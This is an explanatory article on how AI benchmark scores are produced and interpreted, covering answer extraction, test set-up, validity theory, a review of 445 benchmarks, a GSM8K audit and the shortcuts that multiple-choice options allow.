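# Interpreting AI benchmark scores: validity, answer format and communication to non-specialists

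## What a benchmark score is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies run a model (the program behind a chatbot, for instance) on the tasks, score its answers and publish the result as one number, usually a percentage. Other people cite that number when they choose a product, draft a regulation or argue about how fast AI is improving.

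*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset fixes the task, so "arithmetic word problems" comes to mean the particular problems in the file. The metric counts successes and failures on individual outputs and combines the counts into one score.

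In the 1960s, a benchmark was a program that a prospective buyer ran on several computers to decide which to purchase. By 1976, the US government was using libraries of such programs in procurement. AI benchmarks come from contests in speech recognition and machine translation that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the mid-1980s. The contests used public data, and a referee scored every entrant the same way. A good score meant progress on one practical task. Raji and colleagues argue that the trouble began when researchers kept this format but used it to support much broader claims about "language understanding" or general ability.

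### Who relies on scores

Developers run benchmarks throughout a model's development, mainly to learn whether the latest change helped. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, links this practice to benchmarks' reputation as quick, cheap tests that a company can run regularly to get frequent feedback.

Buyers want to know how well a product will do on their own work, which is hard to predict from a benchmark score. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how they select language models. The interviewees struggled to relate leaderboard scores to their own use case. They also said that raw scores would incline them to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another would do the job equally well and suit the city's values better.

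Governments buy AI systems too, and they also want to know what a system could help someone do. The US standards agency NIST works on evaluations in domains such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. These readers have less guidance than the people who run the tests. For example, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, excludes the interpretation of results from its best-practice document.

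Journalists usually need to judge whether a new score is newsworthy and whether "beats humans" means what it seems to mean. In its primer *Benchmarks 101* (2025), Aspen Digital recommends looking at sample problems and their solutions, because of two benchmarks with "chemistry" in the description, one may test chemical modelling and the other may be a quiz on laboratory safety.

### From a question to a percentage

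An item is one question or task in a benchmark. An invented example is "How many days after 1 January 2024 is 1 March 2024?" January has 31 days and February 2024 had 29, so the answer is 60. A multiple-choice version might offer A) 59, B) 60, C) 61 and D) 62. Each wrong option, or distractor, matches a likely mistake. Forgetting the leap day gives 59, counting both end dates gives 61, and treating February as having 31 days gives 62.

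The evaluator's software always puts the question inside a prompt, a block of text with instructions for the model. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis instructs models to end their responses to four-option questions with a line consisting of "Answer:" and a letter. Other evaluators word this instruction differently. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, looked at four software libraries that implement the same science benchmark and found four different prompts and three different default settings for temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

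The model then writes its response in tokens (words or pieces of words) until it finishes or reaches a limit set by the evaluator. This limit can greatly affect the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested one small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 1,319 school mathematics problems under different limits. The model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It scored 51.55% with a limit of 256, because 59.2% of its responses were cut off, and 0.08% with a limit of eight. A reader who saw only the 51.55% would think the model was mediocre.

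Some evaluators read off the probability that the model assigns to each option letter instead of having it write an answer. This works if the letter belongs at the position where the software looks for it. Verma tested both methods on one model, using 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The model scored 77.20% with written answers. With the probability method and a prompt format unsuited to that method, it scored 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

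Next, a program has to find the answer in the text, a step called extraction. Artificial Analysis first searches for the line it asked for. If that fails, it tries eight looser patterns in turn, such as "answer is B" or a lone letter at the end, and it always takes the last match in case the model has corrected itself. In another of Verma's experiments, the choice of extraction rule greatly changed the score for one frozen set of responses. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%, and accepting only a number after a set marker gave 87.87%. Looking for phrases like "final answer" or an equals sign gave 54.59%, since it often picked up an intermediate step. The models tested were small and the rules simple, but large models also lose marks this way. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic reasoning, the scoring program compares answers by position, so one missing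 line can lose the marks for a whole row. Light repair of the formatting raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and lowered no model's score.

Someone must also decide how to score a response when the program finds no answer in it. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts such responses as wrong, on the grounds that following the requested format depends partly on ability in the language. That is defensible, but its effect on scores depends on how well the program extracts answers. At first, the program found no answer in 97.99% of one model's Korean responses, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. After the researchers extended the program to recognize ordinary Korean phrasings, the failure rate was below 15% for every model. Careful work removes most of this error. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) checked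 1,280 responses by hand, concentrating on the lowest-scoring runs, and agreed with their extraction program on 98.7% of them.

Marking a multiple-choice item is then trivial. The program compares the extracted letter with the key and records 1 or 0. The published score is the mean of these marks,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $x_i$ is the mark on item $i$. If the evaluator runs the whole test several times, the mean covers every attempt. A model that gets an item right on three attempts out of five earns 0.6 for it.

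Scores are often averaged once more, across several benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in the version current in November 2026, combines nine benchmarks in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives an example: Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general questions, for a total of 26.0. The total doesn't show that the model's knowledge-work score is about three times its science score. The benchmarks also use different units, so the total is not a percentage of correct answers. One benchmark, with a weight of 15%, gives an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, which is calculated by having judges compare the work of two models at a time. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating and divides the result by 2,000 so that it can be averaged with the percentages.

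### One question in three forms

The calendar item could also appear without options, or as a programming task. The answer format is the form a model's answer must take, and it determines what can be marked.

| Answer format | What the model has to produce | What reaches the marker | What earns the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | One of the letters A to D | "B" | The letter matches the key |
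| Short written answer | The number, in any wording | "60", "sixty days", "It falls 60 days later" | The answer means the same as the reference answer, "60" |
| Task checked by running code | A function that takes any year and returns the days from 1 January to 1 March | The values that the function returns for test years, such as 59 for 1900 and 60 for 2000 | Every value is correct |

With four options, the marker sees only a letter and cannot tell whether the model worked out the date or guessed. The options can also reveal a mistake. If a model miscalculates and gets 58, that number will not be on the list, which gives the model a reason to try again.

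A short written answer removes that help and makes marking harder, since "60" can be written in many ways. Evaluators may list the acceptable forms in advance or have a second language model compare the response with the correct answer, which is called answer matching. Artificial Analysis uses answer matching for several of its benchmarks, after validating the checking model against human judgment.

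The marker can score the programming version without reading the answer, by running the code and recording whether the tests pass. The task is also harder, because the function must work for every year. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year gets 2024 right but 1900 wrong, so whether it passes depends on whether the tests include 1900. Correct code can also fail because it runs too slowly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit on one scientific coding benchmark from 60 seconds to 300 because it had been scoring slow but correct programs as failures.

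The test set-up consists of the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing effort and the software that runs the test. It matters most when a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Epoch AI reports that changing the agent software alone moves the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In an experiment described in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic kept the model, agent software and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, chiefly memory. The score rose by 6 percentage points between the tightest and the most generous allowance. Even for plain questions, the way a prompt is sent to the model can affect the score. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the programming interface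 and the ordinary chat window, and accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the programming interface.

### Construct, reliability and validity

A question about 1 March 2024 matters mainly as a sample of something wider, perhaps calendar arithmetic or "reasoning". That wider thing is the construct, which the *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines as the "concept or characteristic the test is designed to measure". Nobody can observe a construct directly, so evaluators have to infer it from the model's answers.

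The inference can go wrong because the measurement is unreliable or because it is invalid. *Assessing the reliability of a measurement*, a textbook chapter by Navarro and Foxcroft, illustrates the difference with a man who steps on and off a bathroom scale and gets the same reading each time. The scale is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give the same result. If he holds a sack of potatoes throughout, the readings still agree, but they are all too high, so they are not a valid measure of his weight.

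Reliability is easier to check than validity, because one can run the benchmark again. Wang and colleagues use test–retest agreement, the probability that two runs on the same item are both right or both wrong. Showing validity requires an argument. NCME defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of scores for a given use, so strictly speaking a benchmark is never valid in itself. The same scores might support "this model handles leap years" but not "this model reasons well". Construct validity concerns whether the scores reflect the ability the test is meant to measure, and benchmarks can fail on this in many ways. If a model has memorised the answers to a reasoning test, it will score high on every run, so repeating the test won't reveal that the score doesn't measure reasoning.

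Writers on testing disagree about whether validity requires reliability. The Center for Applied Linguistics' *What is the relationship between reliability and validity?* states that a test cannot be valid unless it is reliable. Navarro and Foxcroft accept that a measure can give inconsistent results and still be right on average, but concede that a very inconsistent one has little practical use. Their view seems to fit benchmarks better, since a model's answers to single items can vary while its average over many items stays fairly steady.

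### An invented result

Suppose a company reports that, on a test of 198 four-option questions, model A got 168 right (84.8%) and model B got 174 right (87.9%). Each model answered each question once. The example is invented, except for the test's length, which comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that evaluators used for years. Epoch AI now calls GPQA Diamond clearly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

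B's lead of 3.0 percentage points is a difference of six questions out of 198, each worth about half a point. The totals don't show how many questions only one of the models got right. B may have correctly answered every question A did and six more. The totals are equally consistent with B getting right all 30 questions that A missed and missing 24 that A got right, in which case the models' results differed on 54 questions.

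Epoch AI ran a single model, gpt-oss, on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread twice the gap between A and B. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when the set-up stayed the same.

Before repeating that B is the better model, a careful reader would want answers to these questions:

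- What does the company claim on the strength of the score: that B did better on this test, that it knows more science, or that it will do better work for a customer?
- Did both models get the same prompt, the same length limit and the same tools?
- In how many responses did the program find no letter, and did those count as wrong?
- How much of each total could be luck, given that random guessing would bring in about 50 correct answers?
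- Would B still lead if the models had to write their answers without seeing any options?
- Is a gap of six questions larger than the variation one should expect from chance?
- Are all 198 keys correct, and had either model met the questions during training?
- How close are the questions to the work that the reader has in mind?

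## From a score to a claim about ability

In its announcement about models A and B, the company will probably go beyond the two scores and claim that B knows more science, or that B reasons better. These are different claims, and evidence for one may barely support the other. So the first step in reading a score is to write down, in a full sentence, exactly what someone is using it to claim. "B is better" is too vague because it omits what B is better at.

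*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), proposes a three-step method. The first step is to decide whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or about a construct, such as intelligence. The second is to state the claim, and the third is to ask whether the evidence supports it. High marks on standardised maths tests are reasonable evidence that a model's arithmetic is accurate, and so that people can use it as a calculator. High marks on Mathematical Olympiad problems are much weaker evidence that the model is intelligent, because intelligence covers a great deal that the problems don't test.

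### A ladder of claims

The same score can be cited for claims of very different breadth. The company might make the following four claims about model A, ordered from narrowest to broadest.

| Claim about model A | What it adds | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It got 84.8% on this test | Nothing beyond the record | The responses, the answer key and the test set-up |
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Questions that were not on the test | Reason to think the 198 questions are a fair sample of those fields, and similar results on new questions |
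| It knows graduate science | Other sciences, and answers given without options to choose from | Results in fields such as medicine and engineering, and on open-ended questions |
| It reasons like a scientist | An ability that carries over to unfamiliar problems | Results on several kinds of reasoning, inside and outside science; agreement with other reasoning tests; performance on scientific work |

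Salaudeen and colleagues assessed three claims for GPQA, the set of 448 science questions from which GPQA Diamond takes its 198. PhD-level experts answer only 65% of the GPQA questions correctly. The researchers largely accept that a high score shows a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences, since experts wrote the questions and the format resembles that of academic exams. They find that a claim about specialised science in general needs more evidence than GPQA provides, and that a claim about general graduate-level reasoning is largely unsupported. These ratings are subjective, as the researchers acknowledge, and rest only on evidence from the paper that introduced GPQA. A model with a high GPQA score may well reason like a scientist, but showing that would require other evidence.

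"B will do better work for our customers" is a claim about a measurable outcome that the test didn't measure, so it doesn't fit on the ladder. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the research paper behind the brief, treats such claims separately. Suppose a company says that a higher GPQA score predicts a higher score on a PhD qualifying exam. It can check this by giving several models both tests and comparing the results. If the prediction holds, the company can use GPQA to predict exam scores without settling whether either test measures reasoning. If nobody can make the comparison, the company has to argue through a construct, such as scientific reasoning, and needs evidence both that GPQA measures it and that it helps in qualifying exams. A buyer with a specific job in mind may therefore have an easier question to answer than a journalist who wants to know whether a model can reason.

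### Theories of validity

Psychologists worked on this problem long before language models existed. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. An employer who has applicants manipulate blocks only wants to know whether the scores predict good work, and can find out by comparing them with job performance. But there is no agreed measure of anxiety to compare an anxiety test with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained what could count as evidence in such cases.

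Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might take failure badly. Cronbach and Meehl then add results that fit anxiety but not ambition: X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims.

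A theory ties these results together. Cronbach and Meehl call it a nomological network, a set of laws that link the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The network gives the construct its meaning, so if the network is vague, the construct is too. A failed prediction doesn't by itself show whether the test measures something else, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed.

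People also have to accept roughly the same network. If one researcher takes "aggressiveness" to mean attacking others and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. "Reasoning" has the same problem in AI. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish the background concept, everything people might mean by a word, from the systematized concept, one explicit definition. The measurement instrument and the measurements come after both. They observe that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give the example of "mathematical ability". A software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will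 be in an application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking, so they need different definitions and probably different tests.

Cronbach and Meehl's remarks on coaching apply to models that developers have trained with a benchmark in mind. They say that when coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if their schoolwork also improves, and a poor one if it doesn't. A developer could check whether a model that has gained ten points on a coding benchmark has also become better at other coding tasks.

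Cronbach and Meehl held that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not the test itself. Samuel Messick, whose 1989 account became dominant, went further and treated every kind of validity evidence as part of construct validity. In his view, all this evidence informs a single judgement about whether the scores justify a particular interpretation and use, and so do the consequences of that use. *Measurement to Meaning* points to Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Developers of those models have extra obligations, so a benchmark that measures the wrong thing could burden developers of safe models and miss risky models. Messick would regard this as a question of validity as well as policy.

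Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned the idea into a procedure in work that began in 1992. In Kane's argument-based approach, one first sets out each inference between a performance and a decision, then tests the doubtful ones. For model B, the argument might run as follows:

- The software marked B's 198 answers correctly, so 87.9% is an accurate record (scoring).
- B would do about as well on other questions of the same kind (generalization).
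- Models that do well on such questions also do well at laboratory planning (extrapolation).
- A laboratory should therefore choose B (decision).

Even if the first two inferences are sound, the laboratory could waste its money, because being good at exam questions may have little to do with being good at planning experiments.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject the dominant view. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a property of the test, however the results are used. In *Validity and Truth* (2003), they argue that calling the interpretation "IQ scores measure intelligence" valid just means calling it true. They would reserve the word "valid" for tests and distinguish validity from validation, the work of finding out whether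 a test is valid. They also object to defining measurement by correlation, because nearly everything correlates with everything else to some extent, so all tests would be valid. This objection applies to AI benchmarks too, since models that do well on one often do well on others that supposedly measure something else.

Their definition is simple but hard to apply. Nobody has established that "reasoning" is a single attribute that models have in varying degrees, and no test can be valid for an attribute that doesn't exist. Borsboom and colleagues also find that whether "IQ scores measure intelligence" is true depends on one's theory of measurement. The statement is false on the strictest theory they consider, which makes most or all psychological tests invalid, but true by definition on one reading of classical test theory. Neither logic nor evidence dictates which theory to choose, so *Validity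 and Truth* ends, to its authors' surprise, by agreeing with Messick that validity involves norms and values.

*Measurement to Meaning* disagrees with Borsboom because his definition leaves out the decisions people make with scores. That objection seems right for someone who has to act on a score, and Kane's list of inferences is the easiest of these theories to use. But at the extrapolation step, it is still worth asking Borsboom's causal question of what made B's score higher. Memorised answers would undermine the claim even if B's scores agreed with those from other reasoning tests.

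According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers in psychology follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Measurement to Meaning* notes that AI still has no explicit nomological network for its constructs.

### Kinds of validity evidence

Evaluators use a set of standard terms for the evidence that might support a claim:

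- Content validity is how well the items cover what the test is about. A test of "graduate science" that has only biology, physics and chemistry questions leaves out medicine and engineering.
- Criterion validity is how well scores agree with a separate measure that matters to the user. If models that solve more Olympiad problems also solve more linear algebra exercises from a textbook, the Olympiad score has criterion validity for that purpose.
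- Predictive validity is criterion validity for an outcome that comes later. A bank could rank five models on a customer-service benchmark and check, six months on, whether the top-ranked models had resolved the most complaints.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct. If two reasoning benchmarks rank the same models in opposite orders, at least one of them is probably not measuring reasoning.
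- Discriminant validity is the absence of a strong relationship with tests of other things. A reasoning benchmark that ranks models exactly as a quiz on memorised facts does may be a memory test.
- Ecological validity is how closely the task resembles something people do with models. Turning a colleague's plain-English request into a database query is a real task, whereas few people at work ask a model to pick a letter from A to D.

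Salaudeen and colleagues also ask about external validity, which is whether a result holds in other settings, and consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on the score. A benchmark can be strong on one kind of validity and weak on another. For example, a test built from real customer complaints would be realistic, but it might cover the subject poorly if all the complaints came from one bank.

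### A review of 445 benchmarks

The people who create a benchmark are well placed to provide some of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often they do. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 with "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model" in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened the titles and abstracts and removed papers that didn't create a benchmark, weren't mainly about one, or dealt with audio or video, which left 522. When the researchers checked 50 of the screened papers by hand, they found that the model had kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review and two that didn't. A group of 29 experts then sorted the 522 papers by hand and kept 445.

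For each paper, the experts answered a fixed set of questions about how it defined what it set out to measure, where the tasks came from, how it scored the answers, and what its authors concluded. They found that 78.2% of the papers gave a definition. Of those definitions, 47.8% were for contested terms, such as "harmlessness", that people use in several ways or that have no clear definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, the authors picked items only from easily available datasets, and for another 27.0% they did so in part.

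Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. The bar was low, since authors could meet it just by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most papers could not tell whether a gap like the one between A and B was larger than chance would produce.

To see how consistent the coding was, Bean and colleagues had two experts code each of 46 randomly chosen papers. The pairs agreed on 68.1% of answers, averaged over 30 questions. Because people who answer at random also agree sometimes, the researchers report Brennan–Prediger kappa as well:

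$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $k$ is the number of possible answers. Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by answering at random. The mean kappa was 0.524, which the researchers call moderate.

Agreement was lower on the questions behind the best-known findings. The experts agreed 53.66% of the time on whether a paper gave a definition at all. This was a yes-or-no question, so kappa was $2 \times 0.5366 - 1 = 0.073$, barely better than tossing coins. Kappa was 0.317 for whether the definition was contested and 0.305 for whether the authors assessed their benchmark's validity. It was 0.939 for whether the benchmark was publicly available, and easy questions like this raise the mean. Some disagreements may cancel out in the totals, but it would be unwise to treat 47.8% or 53.4% as precise.

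The experts agreed well on whether a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition (kappa 0.854), answering yes 435 times and no 18 times. Much of the overclaiming may therefore happen later, when other people cite the score. For instance, *Measurement to Meaning* reproduces an announcement in which Anthropic presents GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues blame not only bad benchmarks but also how people interpret and market results.

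The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024, with only 14 of the 2,189 candidates from the first two years, so it can't show whether practice has improved since. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist journals. The sample includes papers by company researchers, often written with academics, but it lacks some of the tests that feature in product announcements. Each paper counts once, however many people use its benchmark. More recently, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies of evaluation practice and found agreement that reporting remains a weak point.

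Branford and Kraft draw the harsher conclusion from the 445 papers that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading because they lack construct validity, or evidence for it. The review doesn't fully support this, because a paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test, and a benchmark with a contested definition of "reasoning" can still show which models solve more of a particular kind of puzzle.

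### Auditing one benchmark: GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings and tried it on GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems. They chose GSM8K because it does well on many of the checklist's points.

Bean and colleagues began with how GSM8K is defined. Its creators describe it as a set of problems that need only basic arithmetic and are useful for probing "informal reasoning", which makes clear both the task and the ability it is meant to test. The creators add that the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and logical reasoning together, so a wrong answer could reflect a failure of either. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much it demands of each skill.

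The audit next looks for other abilities that could affect the score, such as calculation. In an invented example, a school buys 3 boxes of 48 pencils and gives away 17, and the model must find how many are left. A model can understand the problem and still get $3 \times 48$ wrong. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator, but another evaluator might not, and the scores would then differ for reasons unrelated to reasoning. The audit proposes that models answer with an expression, here $3 \times 48 - 17$, and that the scoring software calculate the result.

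The problems themselves did well in the audit. Annotators wrote them from scratch using varied prompts, and other people checked them, so GSM8K doesn't inherit flaws from an older dataset. The audit recommends adding reworded versions of the same problems, since small changes in wording can cause language models to make mistakes. GSM8K is also statistically stronger than most benchmarks because it has a large sample and reports results from several runs with standard deviations.

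GSM8K has no secret set of problems and no canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. Models did much worse when other researchers tested them on new problems of the same kind, which probably means that contamination had raised their GSM8K scores. The creators also didn't analyse the models' mistakes, though other researchers later sorted the errors into types and used the results to improve models. The creators explain how GSM8K improves on earlier sets of maths problems, but not how solving such problems relates to logical reasoning in general.

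Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school maths questions, but that anyone who extends the interpretation to "logical reasoning" needs to explain the connection more clearly. Their conclusion supports the second claim on a ladder like the one for model A, but not the fourth. Most of the audit required only the paper that introduced the benchmark, so a journalist or procurement officer could do much of it too. The exception was the contamination check, which required writing new problems and running the models again.

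### When there is no time for full validation

Developers may object that validation on this scale takes too long. Psychologists have spent more than a century improving intelligence tests, but GPQA went from hard to saturated in a few years, and a company may replace a model before a year-long study of its use ends.

The objection is a good reply to anyone who demands proof that a model "reasons" before its release, but a much weaker defence of claiming without proof that the model reasons. A company that has no time to validate the broad claim can still make the narrow one, by writing "graduate-level multiple-choice questions" instead of "graduate-level reasoning". *Measurement to Meaning* similarly defends existing benchmarks by arguing that an imperfect test can support a valid claim if the claim is narrow enough.

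The amount of evidence required should also depend on what could go wrong. *Measurement to Meaning* would accept fairly light evidence for a claim about reasoning in puzzle games but would require strict conditions and independent replication for medical triage. The same score and claim could therefore justify going ahead in one setting but not the other. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that developers state, before deployment in critical areas such as healthcare, which claims their evaluations are meant to support and why the evaluations are good evidence for them. They argue that this would speed up good decisions because people could trust the results, but they offer no data to support this.

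People can use a benchmark before all this work is finished. Different groups can add evidence over time and withdraw a claim when new results go against it. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, but they ask authors to explain any items they skip. Some evidence, particularly about contamination, will go out of date as models change, so somebody will have to repeat those checks.

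Cronbach and Meehl advised that a test without adequate evidence can suggest ideas to check by other means but shouldn't settle a final decision. For example, a laboratory might include model B in a trial on its own work because B answered six more questions correctly than model A, but that difference would not be enough to justify signing a contract.

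## What multiple-choice questions measure

Models A and B chose from four options on every question, so their scores measure how well they pick the answer from a list. A chemist who asks a chatbot the same question supplies no options, and the model has to produce the answer itself. Most people who read "graduate-level science" probably have that ability in mind.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) formally distinguishes producing an answer from choosing one. To produce an answer, a model gets a question $Q$ and must write a response that belongs to $\mathcal{A}_Q$, the set of all correct answers. To choose one, it gets $Q$, a correct answer $a$ and some distractors $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and only has to tell $a$ apart from the distractors. A model that could always tell whether a proposed answer is correct would also be perfect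 at multiple choice, since it could check each option separately. But a model that is perfect at multiple choice may not be able to check answers separately, because it can rely on one of the options being right. In the paper's experiments, Qwen models of several sizes did far better at choosing than at writing an answer or judging each option separately.

### How the options help

The options for the calendar question are 59, 60, 61 and 62 days. A model that has learned only that the answer is 59 in an ordinary year can rule out 59, because the answer for a leap year must be larger. This raises its chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. Multiple-choice questions can therefore reward partial knowledge that would earn nothing if the model had to write a number.

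A model can answer some multiple-choice questions by working back from the options instead of using the skill the question is meant to test. Suppose a question asks for the positive solution of $2x^2 + 3x = 44$ and offers 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model that can't solve quadratic equations can try each number and find that 4 works.

Spotting the odd one out may require no knowledge of the subject. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed Gemini 2.5 Pro only the options of a school science question: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It picked the engine, the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. This was correct because the hidden question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the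 glass bottle and got the question wrong.

Chandak and colleagues found similar giveaways in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. In a biology question, the correct option lists six parts of a cell and the others list three at most. In a chemistry question about a change in entropy, the correct option is 0 with no unit, while the other nine have units. Gemma 3, a Google model, calculated 2.88 J/K for the chemistry question, found no such option and chose the closest, 3.2. That was wrong, but choosing the closest option would lead a model to the correct answer if its arithmetic were only slightly off.

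Answer options can also lower a model's score. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that calculate correctly and then choose the wrong option, for instance after a mistake in converting units. When none of the listed numbers is right, some models also fail to choose "Something else" and recalculate repeatedly to reach one of the numbers. About 29% of a Gemma model's multiple-choice responses and 14% of a Llama model's showed this second problem.

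### Correcting for guessing

The standard correction for lucky guesses assumes that the model knows the answers to a share $c$ of the questions and guesses blindly among $k$ options on the others. Its expected score is then

$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{k}.$$

Subtracting $1/k$ from both sides gives $p - 1/k = c\,(1 - 1/k)$, and so

$$c = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

Correcting for guessing lowers model A's score from 84.8% to 79.8% and model B's from 87.9% to 83.8%. A would have known 158 answers and guessed 40, getting 10 of those right. B would have known 166 and guessed 32, getting 8 right. The gap grows from 3.0 to 4.0 percentage points, but this isn't extra evidence that B is better, because the formula increases the chance error by the same factor. The formula also can't change the order of two models on the same test. It is most useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options.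 A score of 40% corresponds to 33% known answers on a ten-option test but only 20% on a four-option test.

The formula's result depends on its assumption about guessing. If A could always rule out two options when it didn't know the answer, it would guess correctly half the time, and its score would mean that it knew 69.7% of the answers. If A never guessed and all 30 of its errors were confident mistakes, it knew every answer it got right, or 84.8%. Well-written distractors make confident mistakes more likely.

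*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark of intuition about training AI models, partly tests the assumption. Its researchers rebuilt the same questions with two, three, five and ten options and fitted the guessing formula to the scores of four models. The fit was close, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94 for each model (1 would be perfect). However, they also included a "one-option" version, which every model gets right and the formula always predicts correctly, so the $R^2$ values overstate how well the formula fits.

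Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, use the same reasoning to estimate how much a model gains from the options beyond lucky guesses. They compare its multiple-choice accuracy, $A_{MC}$, with its accuracy on the same questions without options, $A_{FT}$:

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right).$$

Suppose B could write the correct answer to 70% of the 198 questions. Blind guessing on the rest would raise its score to 77.5%. Its actual score is 87.9%, so the other 10 points or so would have to come from something else in the options.

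Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied when the models could reason. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options if a model finished reasoning before it saw the options and then immediately chose a letter. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored well above what they scored when writing their own answers. Hiding the options until the reasoning is over avoids this advantage, but only for models that can then answer without further reasoning, which the "reasoning models" in the study could not do. Including "none of the above" among the options, sometimes as the correct answer, reduced the advantage, but harder distractors didn't reliably do so.

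### Answering without the question

Researchers can measure how much the options give away by hiding the question. They had done this with ordinary prompts before 2025, but Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's own training questions if the benchmark had any, and otherwise half of the test, then scored the model on questions it had not trained on. The last column of the table corrects their results for guessing.

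| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Choices-only accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many fields) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images, with the image hidden too) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (questions that invite popular misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

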